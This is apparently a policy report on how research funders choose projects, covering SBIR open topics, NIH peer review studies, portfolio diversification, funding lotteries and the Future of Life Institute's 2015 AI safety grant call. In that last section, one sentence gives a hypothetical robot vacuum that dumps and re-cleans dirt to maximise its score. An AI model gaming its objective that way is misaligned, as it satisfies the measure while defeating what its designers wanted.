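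*The Big Lie About MAWs* (SBTC, 2025) defends repeat winners, arguing that they have higher Defense Department sales and investment than other firms and that many of their later contracts are missing from the data. SBTC is a trade association for small technology companies and has an interest in the outcome. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Should SBIR Reauthorization Include Limits on Multiple Award Winners* adds that repeat winners license technology, spin off start-ups and build expertise as military suppliers. Some military products also have no civilian market, such as hypersonic missiles, an example given by Erin Neal, a lobbyist who works with SBIR companies, in Zhang's *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (2026). A firm that makes parts for such missiles could serve the Air Force well without attracting venture capital. It should still win military contracts outside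 SBIR, though, and Conventional awards did not increase those.

The dispute helped delay the programme's renewal, and its legal authority lapsed for six months. Senator Joni Ernst wanted to cap each company's lifetime SBIR awards at $75 million. The law that President Trump signed in April 2026 left out that cap, but from fiscal year 2027 it requires agencies to limit how many proposals a company can submit.

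It is too early to say that Open topics avoid lock-in. Howell and colleagues show that nearly all Open applicants in 2020 were new to the Air Force programme, compared with about 60% of Conventional applicants in 2019. But the Open competition was only two years old, so firms had had little time to become regular winners.

### Was it openness, or different firms?

Almost 10% of applicants to Open topics already had venture capital, compared with 2% of applicants to Conventional topics, and fewer had held defence contracts. Dillon reports a GAO analysis of the Air Force that found a similar difference among winners. Nearly 43% of 1,001 Open winners had no experience of federal contracts, compared with 14% of 771 Conventional winners.

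Better applicants alone would not explain the result, because the study compares winners with losers in the same topic. But the Open competition might have attracted firms that had more to gain from an award, in which case the Air Force could have recruited such firms and kept its narrow topics. Howell and colleagues give three arguments against this explanation.

Controlling for each firm's age, size and technology barely changed the results. Splitting the sample by age and size showed that the advantage of Open awards in winning military contracts came mainly from older and larger firms, the opposite of what one would expect if start-ups explained it. For venture capital, the Open advantage was 22 points among younger firms and close to zero among older ones, so the type of applicant does seem to matter there. Under strict assumptions, hidden differences between firms could account for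 about half of the Open advantage in contracts and venture capital.

Their next test used only Conventional topics, which varied in specificity. To measure this, they turned each proposal's abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how widely the proposals within a topic varied. "Landing Gear Fatigue Model K Modification" was among the most specific topics, and "Wearable Device to Characterize Chemical Hazards for Total Exposure Health" among the least. Winning a more specific topic lowered a firm's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points, while winning a less specific one raised it by about four points, a difference of 7.4 points.

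This is weaker evidence for openness than it first appears. With controls added, the penalty for specific topics (−6.9 points) and the advantage of broader ones (+6.4 points) almost cancelled out for highly original patents, so broader topics may do less harm without doing much good. They did not significantly increase venture capital, and their gain in military contracts was no longer significant with the controls. A request for a wearable chemical sensor is also much narrower than an invitation to propose anything.

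The last test covered 507 firms that had applied to Conventional topics before 2018 and later applied to the Open one. With controls, winning an Open award raised their chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7. The effect on venture capital was smaller and not significant. This is the most persuasive of the three tests, because these firms had already applied to the programme without an Open topic. However, a firm may submit different projects to the two kinds of topic, such as work it does only for the military to a Conventional topic and its best commercial product to the Open one.

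The abstract of an earlier working paper of *Opening up Military Innovation* also lists a comparison between open topics and two reform programmes that attracted similar firms but specified their topics. This comparison is closer to the experiment a funder would want, but it is not among the three main tests in the later version.

The Open competition also differed in its funding terms, because in most rounds the Air Force offered to match money that Phase I winners raised elsewhere if they went on to Phase II. In the rounds without this offer, the estimated effect on venture capital was 7.4 points but not statistically significant, so matching may have contributed to the overall effect. The tests give good evidence that openness helped firms win military contracts and produce original patents, and weaker evidence that it attracted investors.

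### What carries over to research

The Air Force could not write a topic for a technology it had never heard of, but an open call let firms tell it about such technologies. Research funders have the same problem, and it may be worse in a young field, where nobody knows which questions will matter. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the researchers' summary of their study for Microeconomic Insights, suggests that open calls may work best where barriers to entry are low and useful work is already under way outside the funder's own sector.

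A funder may get some of the benefit of open topics by broadening its specified ones. In an earlier study, Howell found large gains from SBIR awards at the Department of Energy, whose topics typically cover a whole area, such as "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies". But the department also gave about half of its 2019 awards to firms with no recent wins, twice the Defense Department's share, so breadth may not be the only reason for the gains. Agencies' labels are an unreliable guide to breadth. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) found that more than a third of the "conventional" solicitations at three agencies were as broad as other agencies' open ones. GAO had earlier warned that the Defense Department may define some open topics too narrowly.

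The case offers much less support for using open calls to redirect academics. The Air Force aimed its Open topics at firms already developing something for commercial customers. Such a firm could add the military as a customer without giving up its original market, so the programme could succeed without changing what anyone worked on. An academic who takes up a new subject, however, usually has less time for the old one. If an academic instead presented existing work as relevant to a call, the funder would have paid for the same relabelling that worries observers of directed calls. Howell and colleagues did not measure whether firms changed the direction of their research, so their results do not show whether open calls redirect people better than directed ones do.

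Their outcomes also miss much of what science produces. A military contract shows that someone wants a product. A failed replication or a proof that a method cannot work may be more valuable to a field, but nobody will buy it and its author cannot patent it. Lock-in is also harder to interpret in research. A laboratory that wins the same funder's grants for ten years may be the academic version of an SBIR mill, or it may be building expertise that the field lacks. The number of grants cannot distinguish these cases, so a funder would have to check whether researchers outside the programme use the laboratory's results.

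The Air Force had an unusually easy way to judge open proposals. Its officials could ask whether some part of the military might buy the technology, and within a few years contract records showed whether it had. Each award was $50,000, so mistakes cost little, and the Air Force could fund about half of the proposals. A funder of a young science has no customer like the military, and its applicants may disagree about the field's main problem. If it lets them propose anything, its reviewers have to decide which problems matter as well as which proposals are good, and their preferences can shape the field as much as a list of topics would.

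## How review panels choose, and what that does to a portfolio

NIH has long relied on reviewers to judge both the research question and the scientist. Its standard grant, the R01, supports a laboratory for three to five years, usually on a question the applicant has chosen, so NIH's panels influence which questions get money as well as which scientists do. R01s accounted for half of the agency's grant spending, according to Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013).

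### From scores to grants

NIH sends each application to a panel organised around a theme, such as cellular signalling. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the panel scores it. At least three members write critiques and give the application a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel normally discusses only the half of its applications with the best preliminary averages. After the discussion, every member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages the scores.

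The members who wrote critiques have more influence than this suggests. They announce their final scores aloud, and the others must tell the panel if they intend to score outside that range.

Until late 2025, each NIH institute ranked its applications by average score and funded them in order until its budget ran out. In Li's data, institutes departed from that order less than 4% of the time. Nearly all research on NIH panels describes this system.

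### Reviewers who work near the applicant

Panel members are active scientists, so some of them study the same questions as the applicants. Li used almost 100,000 applications to find out what difference this makes. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Scientists whom reviewers cite may be better than other applicants, so Li could not just compare the two groups. Panels have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard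 deviation.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. NIH expects so much preliminary work that researchers often publish the proposed study even if they don't get the grant. She searched for papers by each applicant that matched the application's title, and counted those papers' citations. Close reviewers favoured applicants in their own area regardless of quality, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

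That estimate depends on citations, which come mostly from people already in a field, so it provides little evidence about whether panels neglect subjects that few people study. Li herself warned that favouritism can make a field look closed to newcomers.

An experiment by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, seems to contradict her. They ran a real competition at a US medical school for research ideas on endocrine disease, with $2,500 for each of the twelve winners and a chance of larger grants later. The organisers randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals and could not see one another's scores.

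Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by the overlap between a proposal's subject keywords and those of the reviewer's papers. A proposal scored about one point higher with the most distant reviewer than with the closest. That is a large effect, since scores typically varied by only 1.7 points after adjusting for reviewers' strictness and proposals' strength. Proposals were assigned at random, so close reviewers did not score lower because they received worse ones. The researchers think that experts notice more of a proposal's faults, while outsiders see its promise but miss the practical problems.

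The most novel fifth of proposals also scored lower than the rest, but among the more conventional ones, those with a little more novelty scored higher. The study measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The organisers could not assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have been worse in ways that the statistical controls missed.

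Li's result and the experiment's can both be true, partly because the two studies measure closeness differently. A reviewer who has cited a scientist probably respects her work, whereas a reviewer who only shares keywords with an anonymous proposal may think its approach is wrong. The studies also measure different outcomes. Boudreau and colleagues recorded private scores, while Li recorded what a committee funded after its members had talked.

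Suppose a thyroid specialist and a heart specialist each score five thyroid proposals. The heart specialist gives them 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7. The thyroid specialist sees more faults and gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. Her average is lower, at 5.4 against 6.6, but she has singled out one proposal that the heart specialist scored the same as two others. If she argues for it at the panel meeting and the panel defers to her, it is more likely to be funded than if she had not attended.

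The different measures of closeness and the influence of permanent members are better explanations for the difference than anonymity. NIH reviewers know whose work they are judging, but so did the reviewers in the 1,450 evaluations studied in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016), and those who rated their own expertise higher still tended to score more harshly.

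Both results matter when most of a panel's members share one approach. Applicants who take it have more potential advocates on the panel, while those who take a rival approach may have none. *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations*, a study of a Norwegian call for AI research centres, cites research in which committees marked down topics and methods outside their core expertise. If outsiders are lenient when they score alone, as the medical school experiment suggests, an unfamiliar proposal may be at a disadvantage mainly when nobody defends it.

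### The same applications in four panels

*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested how far a result depends on the panel. The study divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels, which followed NIH's procedure and reviewed applications from the same pool of 25 in cancer research. NIH had funded 16 of the 25 at the first attempt.

The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when reviewers agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before the meeting to 0.67 after it, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. One application scored 20 from one panel and 50 from another, on a scale where 10 is the best possible score, and a third panel ranked it too low to discuss.

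Video recordings suggest how discussion could have this effect. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers gave an application a 4, and the chair remarked that this was a very high score given the concerns they had raised. All three changed to 5, and the panel's final score was 50. In another panel, the assigned reviewers started from the same average for the same application, but the final score was 30. Members of a panel come to agree on what a 4 means, but another panel may agree on a different meaning.

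Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) analyzed the experiment further in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* and concluded that the result depended more on which reviewer received an application than on the research it proposed. However, the experiment used few applications, and most of them were good. Agreement is harder to find among good applications because reviewers who can tell a strong proposal from a hopeless one may still disagree about two strong ones.

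Much larger records suggest moderate agreement among reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The reliability of the scores averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.75 is conventionally considered good. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues, so replacing or retraining them would do little to reduce disagreement.

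Random disagreement among reviewers affects which teams win, but it does not push an agency's portfolio towards any particular kind of science. With many panels, it may spread the money more widely. A young field may have only one panel, with no others to offset its errors, so a single reviewer can matter a great deal. The same could be true of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for AI safety research.

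### The penalty on risk

A preference shared by most panels would shift the whole portfolio. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for one in the renewal of R01 grants, for which scientists must compete again every few years. The study covers 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015.

Azoulay and Greenblatt use "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether a project will succeed, which is different from novelty. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was new, and most doctors rejected it, but it was fairly simple to test. Marshall did part of the test by swallowing the bacteria.

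The study measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers from the grant's first period, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

| Sign of risk in the grant's papers | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth compared with safest |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Later work cites a paper but ignores the research it built on | 11.1 points lower |
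| Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics that no other grantee of the same panel and institute was studying | 4.0 points lower |

In relative terms, the riskiest grants were between 9.5% and 24.4% less likely to be renewed. The third row is also relevant to attempts to redirect researchers. A scientist who takes up new topics under a grant already loses some of the value of her earlier expertise, and these results suggest that she is also less likely to keep her funding.

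Novel grants in the NIH sample, by contrast, had higher renewal rates. This can be consistent with the medical school experiment, where only the most novel proposals fared worse. Every grant in the NIH sample had already been funded once, so panels may have already rejected the most novel proposals. Panels may favor new work as long as it seems safe.

Some penalty on risk may be sensible, because many risky projects fail and public agencies must account for their spending. But Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty was larger for newcomers and new subjects. They argue that a sensible funder would penalise risk least in these areas, because it learns the most from trying things where it knows least. Among the grants that won renewal, the riskier ones also produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that panels had held them to too high a standard.

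The data include neither reviewers' scores nor unsuccessful applications for renewal, so some of the gap may come from scientists who never applied again. A wide spread in citations also means that some papers did poorly, so panels may have been responding to those failures rather than to the risk. But the four measures have different weaknesses, and all show a gap in the same direction. The sample also leaves out risky proposals that never won a first grant, so the full penalty could be larger.

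### What an average hides

Panels could penalise risky proposals even if no reviewer dislikes risk, because averaging favours proposals that nobody objects to. A proposal given four marks of 7 out of ten averages 7, so it ranks above one given 10, 10, 4 and 3, which averages 6.75. The second proposal would win under the champion rule described earlier.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked whether scientists would choose projects on the average reviewer score alone. In their main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants ranked sets of four projects that had real titles and abstracts but random reviewer scores.

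The researchers were willing to accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance, a measure of how far the judges' scores lie from their average. A proposal scored 10, 10, 4 and 3 has an average of 6.75 and a variance of about 10.7. This rule adds about 1.1 points to its average, which raises it to 7.8 and puts it ahead of a proposal that every judge scored 7.

The average score still mattered far more than disagreement among reviewers. Raising the average by one standard deviation made a project 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, compared with 1.8 points for the same increase in variance. Scientists valued disagreement more when a project was closer to their own work, and gave it almost no weight when the project was distant. Overall, they did not especially like projects that split the reviewers into two camps. In a second experiment, Carson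 and colleagues cut the budget and asked 250 other scientists which project to drop. These scientists tended to drop one on which reviewers had disagreed more.

Carson and colleagues then applied the main group's preferences to four sets of scores. Doing so would have changed about 5% of funded projects, or 10% with the preferences of the scientists closest to the topic. A funder could get some of this effect by using variance only to break ties, which are common when a few judges give whole-number scores.

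However, these experiments measured preferences, not results, and only about 9% of the scientists contacted completed them. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded biomedical applications and found no association between reviewer disagreement and later citations, though applications with better average scores were cited more. Because the sample includes only funded applications, it cannot show what became of divisive proposals that were rejected, but it gives funders no reason to treat disagreement as a sign of hidden quality.

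Discussion may disadvantage divisive proposals even before scores are averaged. In two experiments reported in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, evaluators saw other experts' scores and could then revise their own. They lowered their scores after seeing worse ones by more than they raised them after seeing better ones. Those who saw worse scores went back to the proposal and looked for more weaknesses. The scientists Carson studied, who judged a finished set of scores, gave a very low mark about the same weight as a very high one. The disadvantage may therefore come more from how scientists respond to critics of a proposal they liked than from how they interpret disagreement.

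### Ten teams and two approaches

Even a panel that scored every proposal perfectly could choose a poor portfolio, because the value of one project depends on what else the funder supports. Suppose a funder can pay ten teams to work on a problem that has two possible approaches. Approach A has a 50% chance of being workable, and approach B a 30% chance. If an approach is workable, each team that tries it has a 20% chance of solving the problem. With n teams on A, the chance that at least one of them solves it is:

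P(A) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

Here 0.8ⁿ is the chance that all n teams fail even though the approach is workable. The formula for B is the same with 0.3 in place of 0.5. If the two approaches are independent, the chance that the funder gets at least one solution is:

1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

A panel that judges proposals one at a time estimates that each A team has a 10% chance of success and each B team 6%. Every A proposal ranks above every B proposal, so if ten good A teams apply, they get all the money.

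| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance of at least one solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 44.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 46.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 47.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 48.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 48.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 47.0% |

The best split is seven teams on A and three on B. A tenth team on A raises the chance of solving the problem by only 1.3 percentage points, because if A is workable, one of the other nine teams has probably solved the problem, and if it is not, another team cannot help. Sending that team to B instead adds 3.4 points.

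This gain depends on several assumptions:

- **Teams on one approach share its main risk.** If each A team had its own separate 10% chance and each B team its own 6%, ten teams on A would succeed 65% of the time and a seven–three split only 60%.
- **The approaches fail for different reasons.** If B could work only when A did, the split would succeed 42.6% of the time, less than the 44.6% from putting everyone on A.
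- **The budget is large enough.** With four teams or fewer, the funder should put them all on A.
- **B is a serious possibility.** If its chance of being workable is below about 12%, even one team on B is a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that a second solution is worth nothing. If the funder would value having both, spreading the teams becomes more attractive.

If the panel's estimates are correct, splitting the teams raises the chance of success by less than four percentage points. The gain can be much larger when the panel is wrong. If the true chances are reversed, 30% for A and 50% for B, the chance of success is 27% with all ten teams on A and 42% with the seven–three split. But if A's chance is 50% and B's is only 5%, the split lowers the chance of success from 45% to 41%. Diversity is most useful where experts may have misjudged which approach is better, as they easily can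 in a young field, and least useful where the only reason to fund a rival approach is that nobody has ruled it out.

A field with several funders may have nobody in charge of the combined portfolio. Madsen and Aagaard examined nearly 20,000 competitive grants from 15 Danish funders and found that the money went disproportionately to a small group of researchers and a limited set of topics. They attribute this to overlapping priorities, criteria that reward past excellence, and a lack of coordination between public and private funders. The overall distribution could have been lopsided even if each panel's choices were defensible. The data do not show that a more even spread would have produced better research, and some topics cost more to study.

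Individual researchers are unlikely to correct the imbalance themselves, since even directed grants did not make the work of the British researchers Madsen and Nielsen studied more diverse. A funder that wants a wider range of topics probably has to support different people.

### Remedies and their results

Funders have tried to correct for these effects by changing who judges, how much one judge can decide alone, and how the final choice is made. NIH has recently given its staff more say in the final choice. NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on a cut-off score and to weigh peer review alongside health priorities, the research workforce and available funds. Under a further proposal in August 2026, panels would still score applications, but staff would learn only whether each one was in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed half.

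Staff who can see the whole portfolio could, in principle, choose the seven–three split that a ranked list rules out, but they could also use that freedom for other purposes. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that the change would reduce peer review to an eligibility screen and shift influence to administrative priorities. It would also be harder to see when a decision had departed from the reviewers' judgement.

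A record number of applications has left panels with less time for each. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30–35% of applications, and those in the middle third can win funding without discussion. If discussion hurts divisive proposals, those in the middle third may avoid some of that harm, but they also lose the chance for an expert to argue for them.

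A second option is to mix fields on a panel. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a 2018 review, describes a proposal to include senior scientists with broad interests, who could counteract specialists' tendency to overvalue their own subjects. The review also cites Li's finding as a reason for caution. A funder that removes the specialists loses the people best able to identify the strongest work. Adding outsiders while keeping the specialists avoids that loss. But outsiders tend to give higher scores, so the funder should not let a proposal gain an advantage because fewer specialists read it.

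Some foundations have given reviewers a "golden ticket", which lets one judge guarantee funding for a proposal whatever the others think. In the ten-team example, if three of ten judges believed in approach B and each had a ticket for one project, the panel would fund seven teams working on A and three on B without anyone having to calculate that split. A panel whose members all preferred A would still fund only A. The S-process, a later method for making AI safety grants, also gives one judge's enthusiasm more weight than averaging would. Carson and colleagues could not test golden tickets directly, but they tested one argument for them, that scientists give bad reviews too much weight, and found little support for it.

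The most radical remedy funders have tried is the partial lottery, which Azoulay and Li recommend. Reviewers screen the proposals, and a random draw decides among those that pass. In another version, reviewers also pick a few outstanding proposals to fund outright, and the draw decides among those in the middle. Gallo and colleagues found that reviewers agree much more about weak applications than about the best ones, which supports having reviewers do the screening and leaving the finer choices to chance.

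New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. According to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, a 2019 article, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has tested partial randomisation since 2017 in a programme that funds 30–50 of about 500 applications a year. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, reports that two larger agencies, the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, had explored the idea but not adopted it. It also warns that lotteries could reduce public trust in research funding.

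A lottery would probably widen a portfolio. If ten A proposals and ten B proposals all passed the screening in the earlier example, drawing ten winners at random would give an average success rate of about 46.5%, compared with 44.6% from ranking the proposals one by one. Deliberately choosing the best split would do better still. But a lottery would not help if nobody had applied to work on B.

Research on funding lotteries has so far mostly measured applicants' opinions. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed people who had applied for Explorer Grants. Of those who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for that scheme, but only 40% favoured one for other grants. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it may not save researchers much time.

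No one yet knows whether lotteries lead to better research. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines a trial in a British programme that evaluates health technologies. Proposals that outside reviewers rated as fundable would go either to a lottery or to the usual committee, and the researchers would compare the health benefits to patients from each group. Applicants who disliked the idea might take their proposals to another funder, which would change the pool of research the trial was meant to study.

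## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for AI safety research

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy, which later added $1,186,000, described this as the first formal call in the field. It published two accounts of the call: *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which appeared a month after the institute announced the awards, and an assessment of the projects about a year and a half after they began. In these accounts, Open Philanthropy links several features of the call to the research that won money, though it only suspects some of these links.

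Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the programme it was judging. By the time of the second account, it also employed Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the call. The institute's staff reviewed both accounts before publication. Any bias probably favours the call, so the criticisms deserve more weight than the praise.

### From a conference to a call

The call grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), AI researchers from universities and companies met experts in economics, law and ethics to identify promising research. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants.

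Two documents came out of the conference. One was a short open letter calling for research to make AI systems do what people want. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, including the three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. By the end of the year it had more than 8,600 signatures. The other document was a list of research questions, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and the institute's president.

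Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, attended the conference and gave the institute $10 million soon afterwards. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces the announcement, in which Musk said that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. The letter therefore seems to have helped raise the money. But CSER (2015) describes Musk as one of its own advisers, so he was already interested in the subject.

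The institute opened the call the same month. Short proposals were due on 1 March and full ones on 17 May, and it announced the winners on 1 July, less than six months after the conference. Open Philanthropy thought this speed caused some of the problems that followed.

### What the institute offered to pay for

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the call to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. Any project with that aim could apply, even if its subject was not on the institute's list of examples.

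The computer science research on that list came under four headings. Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. Validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification can still behave badly. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which could repeatedly dump its dirt and clean it up again. Security means protecting a system from manipulation, and control means ensuring that people can correct a system once it is running.

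Outside computer science, the institute suggested topics such as legal liability for autonomous systems, autonomous weapons, privacy, the effect of AI on jobs, and summer schools for students. It also invited proposals for a centre on AI policy and forecasting. It expected to spend roughly 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. The final split would depend on the number and quality of applications.

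The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. It also wanted the money to "complement, not supplement" conventional funding. Proposals that suited its grants would generally be a poor fit for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA or a company's research budget, and vice versa. Poor prospects elsewhere therefore counted in a proposal's favour, because the research was less likely to happen without the grant.

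Project grants were to be about $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and centre grants up to $1.5 million. The institute capped overhead, the charge that universities add for buildings and administration, at 15%. Some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their universities. Applicants first submitted a summary, a draft budget and a CV. Those who passed this stage wrote a proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these proposals, and a panel then ranked them. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the topic, because the institute hoped to attract researchers new to it.

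Reviewers judged proposals by their expected impact per dollar. They could support a risky project if success would be important enough, unlike the NIH panels that seem to penalise risk. But this rule also favours small budgets. Suppose a $300,000 project would produce twice as much value as a $100,000 project. The larger project produces more in total, but the smaller one ranks higher per dollar, because three projects like it would cost the same $300,000 and produce three times the value of one.

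### The 37 winners

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million, and the institute chose 37 of them. It reported awards of $7.1 million, although the individual amounts in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. Spread over three years, the lower total is about $2.2 million a year, more than AI Impacts' estimate of all spending on AI safety in 2014.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes a public summary of each project. The list below groups the awards by subject.

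| Subject | Awards | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning human preferences, or building in ethical rules | 8 | $1.41m | Russell: inferring what people want from what they do |
| Reliable, secure or explainable AI | 7 | $1.26m | Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State): acting safely in unforeseen situations |
| Proving that AI software is correct | 2 | $0.30m | André Platzer (Carnegie Mellon): checking systems that control cars and aircraft |
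| Highly capable or self-modifying AI | 4 | $0.58m | Benja Fallenstein (Machine Intelligence Research Institute): simple models of AI that accepts correction |
| Groups of interacting AI systems | 3 | $0.45m | Michael Wellman (Michigan): trading algorithms and financial crises |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $0.29m | Katja Grace (AI Impacts): when AI might match human abilities |
| Policy centre | 1 | $1.50m | Nick Bostrom (Oxford): a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre |
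| Law, ethics and economics | 4 | $0.46m | Heather Roff (Denver): human control of autonomous weapons |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45m | Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford): a summer programme for gifted school students |

Several projects would fit in more than one row, but moving them would not change the pattern. Technical research received about 60% of the money, compared with the 50% the institute had expected. Policy and forecasting received 27% instead of 20%, mostly because of the Oxford–Cambridge centre. Law, ethics and economics together received about 7%, as did education, and both shares were roughly half of what the institute had planned. The institute has not published the number of applications in each area, so it is unclear whether these areas attracted few good proposals or the panel preferred technical ones.

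Open Philanthropy was pleased with this variety because it thought the field was too young for anyone to know which directions would matter, and it wanted experts from different backgrounds to try different approaches. The projects were small. The average project grant was about $149,000, and the largest, Russell's, was $342,727.

### Small budgets and the shortage of deep learning

After the first round, AI experts among the reviewers advised the institute on budgets, and it told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) had already stated that too high a budget could harm an applicant's chances. But $100,000 was the bottom of the range in the original call, so some applicants who had planned for a larger grant had a reason to shrink their projects.

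Of the 32 project grants, 10 were below $100,000 and 22 were at or above it, so larger proposals could still win. Three grants were just below $100,000, at $98,400, $98,532 and $99,750, as one would expect if applicants had trimmed their budgets to stay under that amount. However, reviewers could also adjust budgets, and the institute has not published the amounts applicants first requested.

Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspects the pressure on budgets contributed, along with the length of the full proposal and the modest sums on offer. Several applicants told it they were thinking of withdrawing over this, but none of them did, and it had no chance to ask those who had withdrawn why.

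Open Philanthropy also thought that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and that the withdrawals might partly explain this. Only two of the 37 public summaries name deep learning. Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech won $121,642 to study when a deep network will be wrong, and Kaj Sotala, at a non-profit called Theiss Research, won $20,000 to explore whether AI could learn moral concepts as people do. Together, these grants made up about 2% of the money. Other winners may have used deep learning without mentioning it, but it was clearly a small part of a programme meant to prepare for advanced AI, which researchers later built with deep learning.

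The budget advice can explain only part of this shortage, because it reached only the finalists. If 30 of the 300 initial proposals had been about deep learning, and most of those teams had reached the second round and then withdrawn, the advice would be a plausible cause. If only five had been about deep learning, the main cause would be that few teams proposed such work. The institute has not published these numbers, and Open Philanthropy said that it could not share rejected proposals.

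Other features of the call may have discouraged deep learning researchers from the start. The institute preferred work that companies would not fund, and companies were investing heavily in AI. It also refused to pay for computing facilities, which matter more for training large networks than for proving theorems. None of the examples in the call mentioned deep learning, though Russell and his colleagues did suggest studying how a machine's learned concepts would carry over to radically new situations.

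Some people in the field also doubted that studying existing systems would help. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Centre for Effective Altruism, whose project was about which safety work to fund, wrote in its summary that he did not expect superintelligent AI to use the same architectures as the systems of 2015. Applicants who shared that view had good reason to study decision theory or formal logic, whatever the size of the grant.

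### One adviser's favourites

Open Philanthropy had some influence over the choice of winners before it committed any money. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 did. Open Philanthropy thought, but was not certain, that the 10 would not have advanced without his support. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew.

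If that impression is right, about one in nine awards in the field's first call depended on one judge's enthusiasm. The institute had 16 reviewers for nearly 300 applications, so each proposal may have had only a few readers, and one who understood an unusual idea could make a large difference. Amodei's support worked like the champion rule described earlier, but only in the first round. After that, the proposals he favoured needed support from other judges.

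Open Philanthropy took the four awards as a sign that Amodei's presence was probably good for the selection. This is weak evidence, because Open Philanthropy's own representatives attended the meeting where the panel made its final decisions, so the second round did not independently check its adviser's judgement. Open Philanthropy also chose not to name the projects, to protect their reputations, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei moved the portfolio towards particular topics.

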